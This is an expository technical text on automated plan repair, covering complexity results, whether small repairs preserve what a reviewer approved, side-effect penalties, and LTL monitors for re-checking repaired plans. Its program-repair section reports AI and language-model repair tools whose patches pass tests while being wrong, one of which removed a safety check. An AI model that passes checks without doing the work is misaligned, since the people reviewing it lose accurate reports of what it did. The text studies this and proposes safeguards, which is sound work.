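Complexity theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this problem have a plan?" A question is in P if a program can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if a program can answer it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A question is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

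Tom Bylander proved in the early 1990s that deciding whether a problem with STRIPS actions has a plan is PSPACE-complete. One reason is that a plan can be much longer than the description of its problem. Twenty facts can describe more than a million states, and with suitable actions the only plan passes through all of them. Writing such a plan down takes exponential time, but following it takes little memory because a program only has to store the current state.

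### Conservative modification

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, turned Kambhampati and Hendler's principle of conservatism into a yes-or-no question. Given a new problem, an old plan made from the same actions and a number *k*, is there a plan that solves the new problem and keeps at least *k* of the old steps?

The answer depends on what counts as keeping a step. Under a rule called MODDELINS, the kept steps must stay in their old order, but new steps can go anywhere among them. MODDEL is stricter and allows new steps only before and after the old ones. Under MODMIX, order doesn't matter. Steps that a repair adds don't count under any of these rules, so Fix A and Fix B tie in the database migration, each keeping five of the six approved steps. The late backup keeps five steps under MODDELINS and all six under MODMIX.

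Modifying a plan is never easier than making a new one. If the old plan is empty and *k* is 0, the question is whether the new problem has a plan, so a fast method for modifying plans would also work for making them. This stays true if the modeler restricts the actions to make planning easier, as long as the same restriction applies to both tasks.

In the general case, modification isn't harder than planning either. Both are PSPACE-complete. A program that always guesses correctly can choose which steps to keep and then build the new plan one step at a time, storing only the current state and its place in the old plan. A program that can't guess needs at most about the square of that memory, so the problem stays in PSPACE. Nebel and Koehler also show that if planning is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete under some restriction, then so is conservative modification. Choosing the steps to keep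 only adds one more guess to the search.

Finding the largest set of steps that can stay in a plan is PSPACE-hard, so doing this first and filling the gaps afterwards doesn't make repair easy. Whether two steps can both stay depends on whether some sequence of actions leads from one to the other, and answering that is a planning problem. Nebel and Koehler use the hardness result to criticise PRIAR, which decides in polynomial time what to keep before its planner starts. Unless P equals PSPACE, PRIAR can't always find the largest set, even though Kambhampati and Hendler described its task as minimal modification.

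### A logic puzzle in the form of a repair

More surprisingly, Nebel and Koehler found a restriction under which planning takes polynomial time but conservative modification is NP-complete for both MODDEL and MODDELINS.

Their proof encodes satisfiability (SAT), the standard example of an NP-complete problem, as a plan repair problem. In SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "*x* or not *y*". If a repair program can solve every SAT problem, repair is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

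Imagine a table with two tokens for each variable, one marked "true" and one marked "false". There are also some closed locks, one more than there are variables. The planner has five kinds of action:

| Action | When it can run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a variable's "true" token | the token is on the table | the token is gone |
| Remove a variable's "false" token | the token is on the table | the token is gone |
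| Open a lock | the lock is closed | the lock is open |
| Record that a variable has a value | all locks are open and one of its tokens is on the table | the variable has a value |
| Tick a clause | all locks are open and a token that makes the clause true is on the table | the clause has a tick |

Each action changes one fact and requires that this fact not already have its new value. Its other preconditions can only require certain facts to be true. These restrictions make planning easy.

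The old goal is an empty table with every lock open. The old plan removes all the "true" tokens, then all the "false" tokens, and then opens the locks. The new goal is that every lock is open, every variable has a value and every clause has a tick. It doesn't matter which tokens are left.

Planning from scratch is easy. The planner opens the locks while all the tokens are still on the table, then records the values and ticks the clauses. This works even for a contradictory formula, because both tokens of every variable are available at the same time.

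Now suppose the planner may delete only as many old steps as there are variables. For the clauses "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*", that means two deletions. The old plan has seven steps, four that remove tokens followed by three that open locks. The planner can delete at most two of the lock steps, so at least one survives, and its lock stays closed until that step runs. The planner can't record a value or tick a clause until then, and by that point every token removal it kept has already happened.

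If the repair keeps both removals for *x*, *x* has no token left and can never get a value. The repair must therefore delete one removal from each variable's pair, which uses up both deletions. The token left on the table determines the variable's truth value. For example, deleting the removals of *x*'s "true" token and *y*'s "false" token makes *x* true and *y* false. The repaired plan removes the other two tokens, opens the three locks, records both values, ticks the first clause with *x*'s token and ticks the second with *y*'s.

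A repair that keeps five steps exists exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies both clauses. The same construction works for any formula. With *m* variables, the old plan has 3*m* + 1 steps and the repair must keep 2*m* + 1 of them. For 50 variables, there are about a quadrillion ways to choose one deletion from each pair. The difficulty comes entirely from the requirement to keep old steps. Without it, the planner could open the locks first.

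The old and new goals in this example are very different, but repair is still NP-complete when they differ by only one fact. Nebel and Koehler show this by adding a fact, "passed", and an action that makes it true once every lock is open, every variable has a value and every clause has a tick. The new goal is the old goal plus "passed". The planner has to clear the leftover tokens at the end, but otherwise nothing changes. They note that the results also hold if only one fact in the initial state differs, as when a single disk fills up.

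Small changes can't make repair easier than planning for hard domains either, and this is true even if the repair doesn't have to keep anything. Suppose a program could quickly repair a plan whenever someone added one fact to its goal. Starting from an empty plan and no goals, it could add the goals of any problem one by one, so a problem with 20 goals would need only 20 repairs. The program would then be a fast planner. (Nebel and Koehler measure its speed against the size of the problem and ignore the length of the old plan, which can be exponential.)

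The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that SAT takes exponential time even with three alternatives per clause, was refuted in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that time bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but the completeness results still hold and P versus NP remains open.

### The closest plan and the shortest plan

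Fox's distance counts added steps as well as dropped ones, which brings in a second source of difficulty. If the old plan is empty, then

*D*(∅, π′) = |π′|,

so the closest plan is the shortest one. An earlier report, Nebel and Koehler's *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (1993), makes this argument against any definition of minimal modification that also minimises additions. Finding a shortest plan can be hard even where finding some plan is easy. In the blocks world, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks, but Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

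When a failure makes every old step unusable, all repairs lose the same number of old steps, so the closest repair is the one with the fewest new steps. Finding it is then the same as finding a shortest plan. The more of the old plan a failure ruins, the more closest repair resembles shortest planning. Closest repair is never much harder than lowest-cost planning, since Saetti and Scala's translation turns any closest-repair problem into a lowest-cost planning problem that is only slightly larger.

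Modification may be easier under MODMIX, which counts the kept steps without regard to order. Nebel and Koehler couldn't find any domain in which planning is easy but this kind of modification is NP-complete. In the token example, the planner can open the locks, record the values, tick the clauses and only then remove all the tokens. This keeps all seven old steps for any formula, although the removals no longer serve any purpose.

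According to the 1993 report, something similar works in every domain then known to be easy. If a plan can include each of several old steps separately, it can include them all together after some further changes. A program can therefore make any valid plan and then fit in as many old steps as possible. But the result may be of little use to a reviewer, as the late backup shows. The shortcut also doesn't help with Fox's distance, which penalises new steps as well.

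### What the worst cases leave open

A completeness result means that some problems of a given kind are as hard as any in the class, but most of the repairs an executor needs may still be easy. Nebel and Koehler themselves think it plausible that reuse often saves time. Their example is factories that make a production plan for a new part by editing the plan for a similar part, which works well because similar designs there have similar plans. Bylander showed that modification can be more efficient on average, though Nebel and Koehler consider his assumptions about the number of actions unrealistic.

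Tests of programs that reuse old plans gave mixed results. One program, SPA, sometimes took more than five times as long to modify a blocks-world plan as to make a new one. Another, MRL, saved time when planning how to handle e-mail but not in the blocks world.

Much of the lost time went on matching, which means deciding which object in the new problem corresponds to each object in the old plan. Finding the best match is NP-hard, even in the blocks world if the goal has several stacks. An executor repairing the plan it is carrying out can mostly avoid this problem because the objects are the same. The problem returns if the executor searches a library of approved plans for one to adapt to other machines or data.

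### Replaying decisions

The results also seemed to contradict experiments in which planners that reused earlier work consistently outperformed the planners they were built on. Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau, in *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy*, argue that these systems don't modify plans conservatively. Derivational analogy stores the decisions that led to a plan, such as which action the planner chose to achieve which condition, and replays them on the new problem.

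In one of their examples, a truck brings a package from A to B, a second truck brings another package from D to B, and the first truck takes both to C. Then the same task comes up without the second truck. The replay of the old plan's decisions stops at one that no longer applies, and the ordinary planner does the rest. A conservative program would instead try to work around the missing truck and keep using the old plan, perhaps by sending the first truck to fetch both packages.

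Au and colleagues show that replay never enlarges the set of possibilities a planner may have to search, and can make it exponentially smaller. In *Case-based planning*, Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006) accept this as the explanation for the apparent contradiction.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Nebel and Koehler had already written in 1995 that no existing reuse system was conservative, and that such systems use the old plan as a starting point for search. The reply also doesn't affect their result that modifying a plan can't be easier than planning in the worst case, whatever strategy is used. Replay is a good way to save computation, but an executor that needs the closest repair can't rely on it, because it may discard old steps that a valid plan could have kept.

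### Few changes, many possible actions

Many timetable problems are fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that repairs are practical even with a large number of activities, as long as only a few have to move. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013) asked whether the same is true of plans, and which quantities would have to be small. In their basic problem, the old plan stays whole and a program may add steps before and after it.

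| What is small | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of different actions the program may add | tractable |
| Numbers of variables and values that added steps mention | tractable |
| Number of added steps | W[2]-complete |
| Number of added steps and of variables they mention | W[1]-complete |
| Number of variables only | W[*t*]-hard for every *t* |
| Number of values only | para-PSPACE-complete |

The classes in the last four rows contain problems that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. A repair that adds only a few steps can therefore still be hard to find, because the program may have too many actions to choose from. With 1,000 possible actions, there are a million sequences of two and a quadrillion sequences of five.

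Limiting how many different actions the executor can choose from helps much more. Suppose it may add only five different actions, such as mounting a store or deleting temporary files, but may repeat them any number of times. From any starting point it can reach at most 326 states, however large the model is, because the final state depends only on which actions took effect and the order in which they last did so. The executor can check whether the old plan works from each of these states. De Haan and colleagues suggest that repair after an execution failure may be tractable for this reason when limited resources leave few actions available. A reviewer who restricts the executor to a short list of actions therefore also makes its search easier.

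These results still hold if the program may cut steps from the beginning and end of the old plan, but not if it may insert steps in the middle. De Haan and colleagues prove that this version is intractable even when all four quantities are small. In their proof, the program may add only one kind of action, which turns a switch on. The old plan repeatedly turns the switch off and then tries to set a variable, which works only if the switch is on. Inserting an "on" between those two steps sets the variable, so the only hard part is choosing where to insert it, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten places out of 100.

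This proof assumes, as de Haan and colleagues' model does, that a step whose precondition fails does nothing and the plan continues. An executor may not follow this convention. Under the usual STRIPS definition, the failed step would make the whole plan invalid, and the proof would need a different construction.

### Changing one step in a task hierarchy

A single small change is easy to test in an ordinary plan. If a scientist asks whether a rover can take a photograph with its infrared camera instead of the normal one, a program can replace the step and simulate the result. It can also test deleting a step this way, or inserting a new step at each position in turn.

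The same request can be much harder in a hierarchical plan. *Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) proves that deciding whether a user can add, remove or replace one step is NP-complete if the new plan must still follow from the planner's methods. The program must check whether any combination of methods generates the new sequence, and there may be very many combinations.

Behnke and colleagues also studied requests to put one step before another. If the planner may make at most *k* other changes to achieve this, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, and so provably outside NP. They point out that this result depends mainly on *k*, which can be astronomically large, and that a limit of about ten may be manageable in practice. With no limit, the problem is only semi-decidable, which means that a program can find a suitable plan if one exists, but no program can always tell when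 none does.

The database migration has only a handful of methods, so a program can immediately determine that none of them allows Fix A. In a large hierarchy, confirming that even a one-step edit respects the methods may take a long search.

### When keeping the most steps is worthwhile

Nebel and Koehler conclude that reusing as much of the old plan as possible makes sense only where dropping a planned step does harm in itself. If the aim is to save computation, searching for the maximum reuse can take more computation than it saves. But when people rely on the old steps or have to review every change, the extra search may be less of a burden than the disruption it avoids.

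Even then, a reviewer may prefer to limit how far a repair can be from the approved plan rather than require the closest possible repair. A program can check almost instantly whether a proposed repair is within the limit, but proving that no closer repair exists may be as hard as finding a shortest plan.

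## Whether a close repair keeps the approved properties

Suppose the reviewer approved the database migration because a usable copy of the old data would exist at all times. The live database is that copy until the migration starts, and the backup is that copy afterward. When S1 fills up, the closest fix, Fix A at distance 1, is the only one of the three that loses this property. Fix B, at distance 3, keeps it with a copy on S2, and Fix C, at distance 6, keeps it by leaving the old server as it was.

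Tightening the distance limit makes the problem worse. If the reviewer allows six changes, the executor can choose any of the three fixes, but if she allows only two, only Fix A is left. A limit of zero rules out Fix A but still allows the late backup, because Fox's count doesn't depend on order.

In general, a limit of *k* changes protects a property φ only if *k* is smaller than

*r*(φ) = min *D*(π, π′), over all valid plans π′ that break φ,

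which is the distance from the approved plan to the nearest valid plan without the property. For the copy of the old data, *r* is at most 1. The same is true of many other properties, because the executor can drop any step that nothing else in the model needs, and whatever the reviewer wanted from that step goes with it. So no limit of one change or more protects every property she may have had in mind. (Learned policies have the same problem, since training can hold a policy near a reference without keeping what people valued in the reference.)

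An optimal planner can compute *r*(φ) if the modeler adds breaking φ to the goal and asks for the closest repair. But the result applies to only one situation, because a closer plan that breaks φ may become valid after an unforeseen failure.

### Properties that survive small changes

Some properties do survive repair. This usually depends more on what kinds of change the executor makes than on how many.

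A ban on an action is the easiest property to keep. If the approved plan never deletes a server, dropping or reordering steps can't introduce a deletion. Adding steps can't either, however many there are, as long as the executor takes them from a permitted list that excludes the banned action. But the ban covers only the action it names, so it wouldn't stop a permitted command that wipes a server some other way.

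A budget survives a limited number of additions. If the approved plan costs *s* less than the budget, and no added action costs more than *w*, the executor can safely add up to *s*/*w* actions, rounded down. Suppose the budget is $500 and the approved plan costs $380, which leaves $120. If each added action costs at most $40, three additions are safe, since

380 + 3 × 40 = 500.

Fix B adds two actions, so it costs at most $460. A distance limit helps limit the cost, because a plan within distance 3 of the approved plan can contain at most three new actions. But the guarantee depends on *w*. If replicating the data to a new server costs $250, as it might in Fix C, not even one addition is certain to fit. The guarantee also requires that the old steps cost what they did before, and that the executor count additions from the approved plan, not from its own last repair.

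If the executor may not drop a step, the property "this step occurs" survives, but the step may no longer serve its purpose. The late-backup repair, for example, still includes the backup to S1. If S1 stays full, protecting that backup also rules out Fix B, so the executor has to free some space or give up.

Conditions on the state of the world are the hardest to protect, because they can fail even if the repair keeps every old step in its old order. Suppose S1 has room for the backup, but the migration turns out to need temporary space on S1. The executor inserts one action, "clear S1", after the backup. All six approved steps still run and the distance is 1, but the backup has been deleted by the time the migration overwrites the data.

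| Approved property | Dropping steps | Changing the order | Adding steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan never uses action X | holds | holds | holds if the permitted list leaves out X |
| The plan stays within its budget | holds | holds | holds for up to *s*/*w* additions |
| Step X occurs | holds if X is protected | holds | holds |
| A usable copy of the old data always exists | can fail | can fail | can fail |

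### Conditions that every repair must meet

If the reviewer can state what she wants, the executor can treat it as a hard condition and minimise distance only among the plans that meet it. If she requires the copy of the old data, the result is Fix B.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies a simple kind of hard condition, a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. For the migration, the formula could be "no store holds a usable copy of the old data". A planner can enforce the condition by discarding every state in which the formula is true, but it can waste a lot of time in states from which it can no longer avoid making the formula true. Steinmetz et al. therefore have the planner learn to recognize these states as it searches. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than simply discarding the forbidden states or translating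 the condition into an ordinary planning problem.

Hard conditions can leave the executor with no valid plan, for example if S2 is full too and there is no new server. That outcome seems right when the condition protects a company's only copy of its data, but excessive when it protects a preference about when users get a message. A condition may also fail to capture what it was meant to protect. For example, the model may contain the fact "a copy exists on S2", which is true even if the copy is corrupt. A program that formally checks the repaired plan would check that fact, not whether anybody could restore the data.

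### Reasons stored with the steps

Instead of writing a separate list of properties, the modeler can record what each step is for. Kambhampati and Hendler define a validation as a record with four parts,

⟨*E*, *n*ₛ, *C*, *n*_d⟩,

which means that effect *E* of step *n*ₛ satisfies condition *C* of the later step *n*_d. Together, a plan's validations form its validation structure. The structure is consistent if three requirements hold. Every condition and goal has a validation that supports it, no step that might run between *n*ₛ and *n*_d undoes the condition, and every validation leads, directly or through others, to a goal.

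The modeler can stop PRIAR from pruning the backup by giving the migration the condition "the old data are recoverable" and recording

⟨copy on S1, backup, old data recoverable, migration⟩.

If S1 fills up and the planner has no way to free space, PRIAR has to replace the part of the plan that depended on S1. The replacement must still make the old data recoverable, and a backup to S2 does so. Protecting this condition is better than protecting the backup step itself, because the executor can use any step that serves the same purpose. The record can also be used to detect the inserted "clear S1", which undoes the condition between the backup and the migration.

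But the protection ends when the migration runs. An executor could then delete the copy before checking the data, and the validation structure would still be consistent. If the check failed, there would be no copy to restore. The modeler therefore has to record how long the copy must last as well as what it is for, perhaps by making the copy part of the goal.

Kambhampati and Hendler state that their guarantee is relative to the planner's own knowledge. PRIAR can't correct failures caused by an incomplete model, and the researchers suggest adding simulation and debugging to catch them. They also note that when specialist programs rely on a plan, a consistent structure isn't enough, because the specialists may have imposed constraints that the plan doesn't mention. The planner has to track those constraints and respect them whenever it revises the plan.

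### Penalties for side effects

Ideally, the executor could avoid harm without a list of everything that counts as harm. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues start from the idea that a planner should change only what the goal requires. Their simplest version counts the facts that differ between the start and end of the plan, excluding changes the goal requires. This is close to Pozanco and colleagues' disruption measure and also ranks Fix A ahead of Fix B.

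Klassen and colleagues therefore also ask what the plan prevents others from doing afterwards. They start with a set *H* of pairs (*g*, *i*), each consisting of a goal *g* and an agent *i* that could reach it before the plan ran. The plan's score is

Σ *w*(*g*, *i*), summed over the pairs in *H* for which agent *i* can no longer reach *g*,

where *w* is a weight and a lower score is better. In their main example, a robot truck has to drive to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The direct route makes all three of the animals' possible goals unreachable, for a score of 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares on the way, and a plan that does this well leaves only one goal out of reach.

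In the database example, *H* might contain an administrator who wants to restore the old data. Fix A makes restoring it impossible and scores 1, while Fixes B and C score 0. Computing these scores doesn't require anyone to mention a backup or know which step protects the data.

The experiments confirm that a repair with fewer changes can do more harm. In one problem, where robots paint floor tiles, ordinary planning caused six unrequested changes but put none of the listed goals out of reach. Minimising changes cut the six to two but made one goal unreachable. Over the 12 test problems, minimising changes lowered the number of unreachable goals in only four, three of which were versions of the same storage problem. Planning to preserve the goals themselves lowered it in all five problems where ordinary planning had made any goal unreachable. It was also slow, taking 38 seconds on the truck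 problem, compared with half a second for ordinary planning. The problems were small and the researchers chose domains in which agents can get in each other's way, so the results are best read as a demonstration.

The scores also compare only what is possible before the plan starts and after it ends. Suppose Fix B's executor disconnects S2 during the migration and reconnects it afterwards. If the migration crashed halfway through, the administrator would have no copy at hand, but the plan still scores 0. Klassen and colleagues also note that their method considers only goals that agents might pursue immediately after the plan, and that it requires a model detailed enough to represent, for example, whether a vase is broken.

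Planning models often lack such detail because people write them by hand for one task. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete objectives may become a serious problem for planners in the future. Learned models could help by describing more of the world, including many of a plan's side effects, but they won't describe everything. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable because of practical limits on how precisely anyone can model the world.

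Hard conditions, recorded reasons and side-effect penalties therefore all miss properties that nobody recorded, and even Fix B might lose one. Suppose S1 is encrypted and S2 is open to outside contractors. Fix B keeps a copy at all times, serves the backup's recorded purpose and blocks none of the listed goals, but it also gives the contractors access to the customer data. The reviewer never wrote "the copy must be private" because the question didn't come up with S1.

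### What unchanged steps carry with them

Unrecorded properties are also the best argument for stability. The approved plan contains choices whose reasons nobody wrote down, and an executor that keeps those choices will often serve their original purpose without knowing what it was.

Suppose S1 has plenty of space, but the e-mail service is down, so the executor has to notify users by text message. If it replans from scratch and looks for the shortest plan, it drops the backup, since nothing in the model requires one. The closest repair, at a distance of 2, replaces only the e-mail and keeps the backup, because dropping the backup as well would raise the distance to 3.

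Closeness failed in the earlier case because the backup itself failed. The executor then had to decide what would count as a substitute, and the old plan gave no basis for deciding. Staying close to the old plan is therefore a good way to protect unstated intentions in the parts that still work, unless a new step undoes them or an old step no longer does what it used to, but it helps little in choosing a replacement for the part that broke.

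Unchanged steps can also reduce the work of review. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020) formalizes this for control programs that repeatedly choose a robot's next action. A module is a part of such a program that the rest of the program can treat as a single action. If a change stays inside one module, a checker can verify that module alone, much as it would verify a new action. Every change has a smallest module that contains it, but if that module is the whole program, the checker has to verify more or less everything again.

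How much review effort is saved depends on where a change is and what it affects. Replacing an e-mail with a text message at the end of the migration affects little else. Dropping the backup is an even smaller edit, but it changes what would happen if any later step failed, so the reviewer has to reconsider the whole plan.

### Evidence from program repair

Automated program repair provides large-scale evidence of what happens when a program looks for a small fix that satisfies the written requirements. The system edits faulty code until it passes a set of tests. The tests correspond to the recorded properties, and whatever else the developers wanted corresponds to the unrecorded ones. *ComPass* (2026) defines the usual terms. A patch is "plausible" if it passes the tests, "correct" if it also does what the developers' own fix was meant to do, and "overfitting" if it passes the tests but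 is not correct.

The best-known early result closely resembles Fix A. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined patches from three repair systems. One of them, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs, but they found a correct patch for only two. Some of the tests had checked only that the program finished without an error code, not what it computed.

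Of the 181 patches that did pass the tests, 163 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some of these patches removed critical checks or introduced new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18.

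When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again, it found no patches. The right fixes may have been outside the range of edits it could make. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two later systems and found that wrong patches that pass every test are typically orders of magnitude more common than correct ones. So a system that stops at the first patch to pass will usually stop at a wrong one unless it has other information to guide its search.

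Language models do much better than GenProg and make different mistakes. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three repair tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. On average, 7.8 per cent of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests failed the developers' full test suite. Using a program that writes tests to tell two patches apart, the researchers also found that 29.6 per cent of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the human fix.

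Different behaviour can still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something that used to work.

One of those patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In a certain mode, it wrongly rejected ordinary points too. The human developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The repair tool made SymPy skip the check in that mode, which allowed invalid points as well as ordinary ones. Both patches change a line or two, so their size doesn't show which one kept the safeguard.

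However, deletion is no longer the typical fault. In the same sample, the tool's patch differed from the human fix by adding behaviour in 27.3 per cent of cases and by omitting something in 5.2 per cent. A penalty on distance would discourage unnecessary additions, so this is some evidence for closeness. But in the largest group, 46.8 per cent, the patch changed the same behaviour as the human fix in a slightly different way.

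The results are worse when the written requirement is narrow. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports that, of 31 manually checked GPT-4o patches for crashes in an operating system's kernel, 14 stopped the crash but had little or nothing in common with the real fix. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), a study of patches for security holes, the average patch scored 0.83 out of 1 for keeping the program working but only 0.25 for closing the hole. About one patch in ten left the program working but still insecure, the kind of failure users are least likely to notice.

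Tests that a model writes for itself are not a sufficient safeguard either. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) looked at 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed automatically generated tests. Fifty of them (21.8 per cent) failed the developers' tests.

Software maintainers apply standards that test suites don't cover. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68 per cent of the original human patches. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem.

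The models in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. Stronger models or a round of feedback might well close much of the gap. Tests can also reject good fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular fix. None of these studies compared small patches with large ones for the same bug. They show that small patches can pass every written test and still lose something people wanted, but not how often a larger patch would have kept it.

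An executor can at least check whether a test provides evidence about the property in question. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran repair agents' tests on both the original faulty code and the repaired code. A test that passes on both is no evidence that the bug is gone. When the agents received the test results from the faulty code, the share of repairs they finished without adequate evidence fell by 7.8 percentage points, with no detectable loss in successful repairs.

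The migration plan's data check has this weakness because it covers only the migrated data, so it passes under both Fix A and Fix B. A trial restore of the old data before the migration would distinguish the two fixes, because Fix A has no copy to restore.

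## Re-checking a repaired plan against safety rules

Many of the reviewer's requirements concern the order of events. The copy has to exist before the migration, for example, and users have to hear about the change at some point. If she writes these requirements in a formal language, a program can check every repaired plan against them, including those whose repairs look too small to need checking.

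### Rules about sequences

The usual language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. His formulas describe runs that never end, whereas a plan has a last step. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to verify plans written by language models, therefore use a version for finite sequences that Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published in 2013. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

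| Formula | Meaning at a given step |
|---|---|
| **X** *p* ("next") | there is a next step, and *p* holds there |
| *p* **U** *q* ("until") | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that |
| **F** *p* ("eventually") | *p* holds now or later |
| **G** *p* ("always") | *p* holds now and at every later step |

One of the survey's examples is **G**(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent is not authenticated. For the database, the rule "no migration before a backup" becomes

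(¬migrate **U** backup) ∨ **G** ¬migrate.

Here "migrate" is true at a step that overwrites the data in place, and "backup" is true at a step that copies the old data to any store. The second half of the formula allows plans that never migrate in place. Without it, Fix C would break the rule, because "until" requires a backup to happen eventually.

### A monitor for one rule

A program can check the rule with a monitor automaton, a small state machine that reads the plan one step at a time. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that software can build such an automaton from any finite-sequence formula, so that it accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. It uses these automata to compare rules of unequal importance.

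The monitor for the backup rule has three states and starts in "unprotected". From there, a backup moves it to "protected", a migration moves it to "broken", and any other step leaves it in "unprotected". Once it reaches "protected" or "broken", it stays there. A plan passes unless the monitor ends in "broken".

| Plan | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix A | stays unprotected when the application stops, breaks at the migration | fails |
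| Fix B | stays unprotected when S2 is mounted, becomes protected at the backup and remains so | passes |
| Fix C | stays unprotected throughout, since nothing migrates in place | passes |
| Late backup | breaks at the migration, before the backup runs | fails |

The late backup, which was at distance 0 from the approved plan, fails as clearly as Fix A.

This monitor still wrongly passes the plan that clears S1 between the backup and the migration. The modeler can fix this by adding a transition that returns the monitor to "unprotected" whenever a step destroys the last copy. She can also write the rule about the state of the world instead of the steps, as **G**(migrate ⇒ copy), where "copy" means that a usable copy exists just before the step runs. Either way, the model must specify that clearing S1 deletes the copy.

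### Checking only what changed

After a small repair, a program doesn't have to check the whole plan again. Suppose the approved plan is *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. While checking it for the first time, the program stores the pair (*s*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ) after each step, where *s*ᵢ is the state of the world and *q*ᵢ is the state of the monitor. If actions are deterministic, each pair depends only on the previous pair and the next step:

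(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *q*ᵢ₊₁) = *T*(*s*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁).

When a repair arrives, the program simulates the repaired plan from the pair stored just before the first changed step. It stops as soon as its current pair equals a stored pair (*s*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ) and the remaining steps are exactly *a*ᵢ₊₁, …, *a*ₙ. From that point, *T* would receive the same inputs as before and produce the same pairs. The approved plan met its remaining preconditions, reached the goal and kept the rule, so the repaired plan does too.

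After an execution failure, the world no longer matches the stored states, so the program has to start from the state the executor observes. When it compares this state with the stored ones, it only needs to check the facts that appear in the remaining preconditions, the goal or the rules. Comparing every fact would never find a match in the database case, because S1 is now full and stays full. A STRIPS action adds and deletes the same facts whatever else is true, so two states that agree on the relevant facts will still agree on them after the same actions.

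For Fix B, the program simulates mounting S2 and backing up there. The application is then running, the monitor is in "protected", and the five remaining steps are the approved ones, so the program can stop after simulating two of the seven steps. For Fix A, the relevant facts also match those stored before step 2, but the monitor is in "unprotected" instead of the stored "protected". The program therefore continues and finds the violation at the migration, which it would have missed if it had compared only the facts about the world.

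The saving grows with the length of the plan. Suppose a repair replaces step 121 of a 200-step plan with three new steps. A full check simulates all 202 steps of the repaired plan. The incremental check simulates only three if the pairs match right after the new steps. If the repair leaves a temporary file that matters to a later step and disappears only at the old step 131, the incremental check simulates 13 steps. If the pairs never match, it simulates 82.

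A computer can simulate a few hundred symbolic steps almost instantly, so this matters mainly when each step needs a detailed physical simulation. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *GAVEL* that the household simulator OmniGibson needed roughly 17 minutes for each plan of about 12 actions. At that rate, 202 steps would take nearly five hours and three steps about four minutes.

### Where the shortcut fails

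If an action can have several outcomes, as when mounting a store sometimes leaves it read-only, a single stored pair no longer determines what follows. The program then has to store every pair that each step might lead to, and it can stop early only if every pair possible after the repair is among them. This check isn't enough for a rule about probabilities, such as one that limits the chance of losing data to 1 per cent, because the repair may make a bad outcome more likely without adding a new one.

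Durations cause a different problem. If mounting S2 takes 20 minutes, the relevant facts may all match afterwards, but the rest of the plan runs 20 minutes late and the application may come back after its maintenance window has closed. The modeler can add the time to the state, but then a delayed plan never matches the stored one. It is more useful to store how late each step could start without breaking a rule, and to let the program stop if the delay is smaller than that.

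Both the shortcut and the full check depend on the model being correct. If mounting S2 disconnects the live database but the model doesn't include this effect, both checks will pass the plan.

### Validators and model checkers

The simplest tool is a plan validator such as VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004. It simulates a plan written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and checks whether it is valid. A validator that checks only this accepts Fix A.

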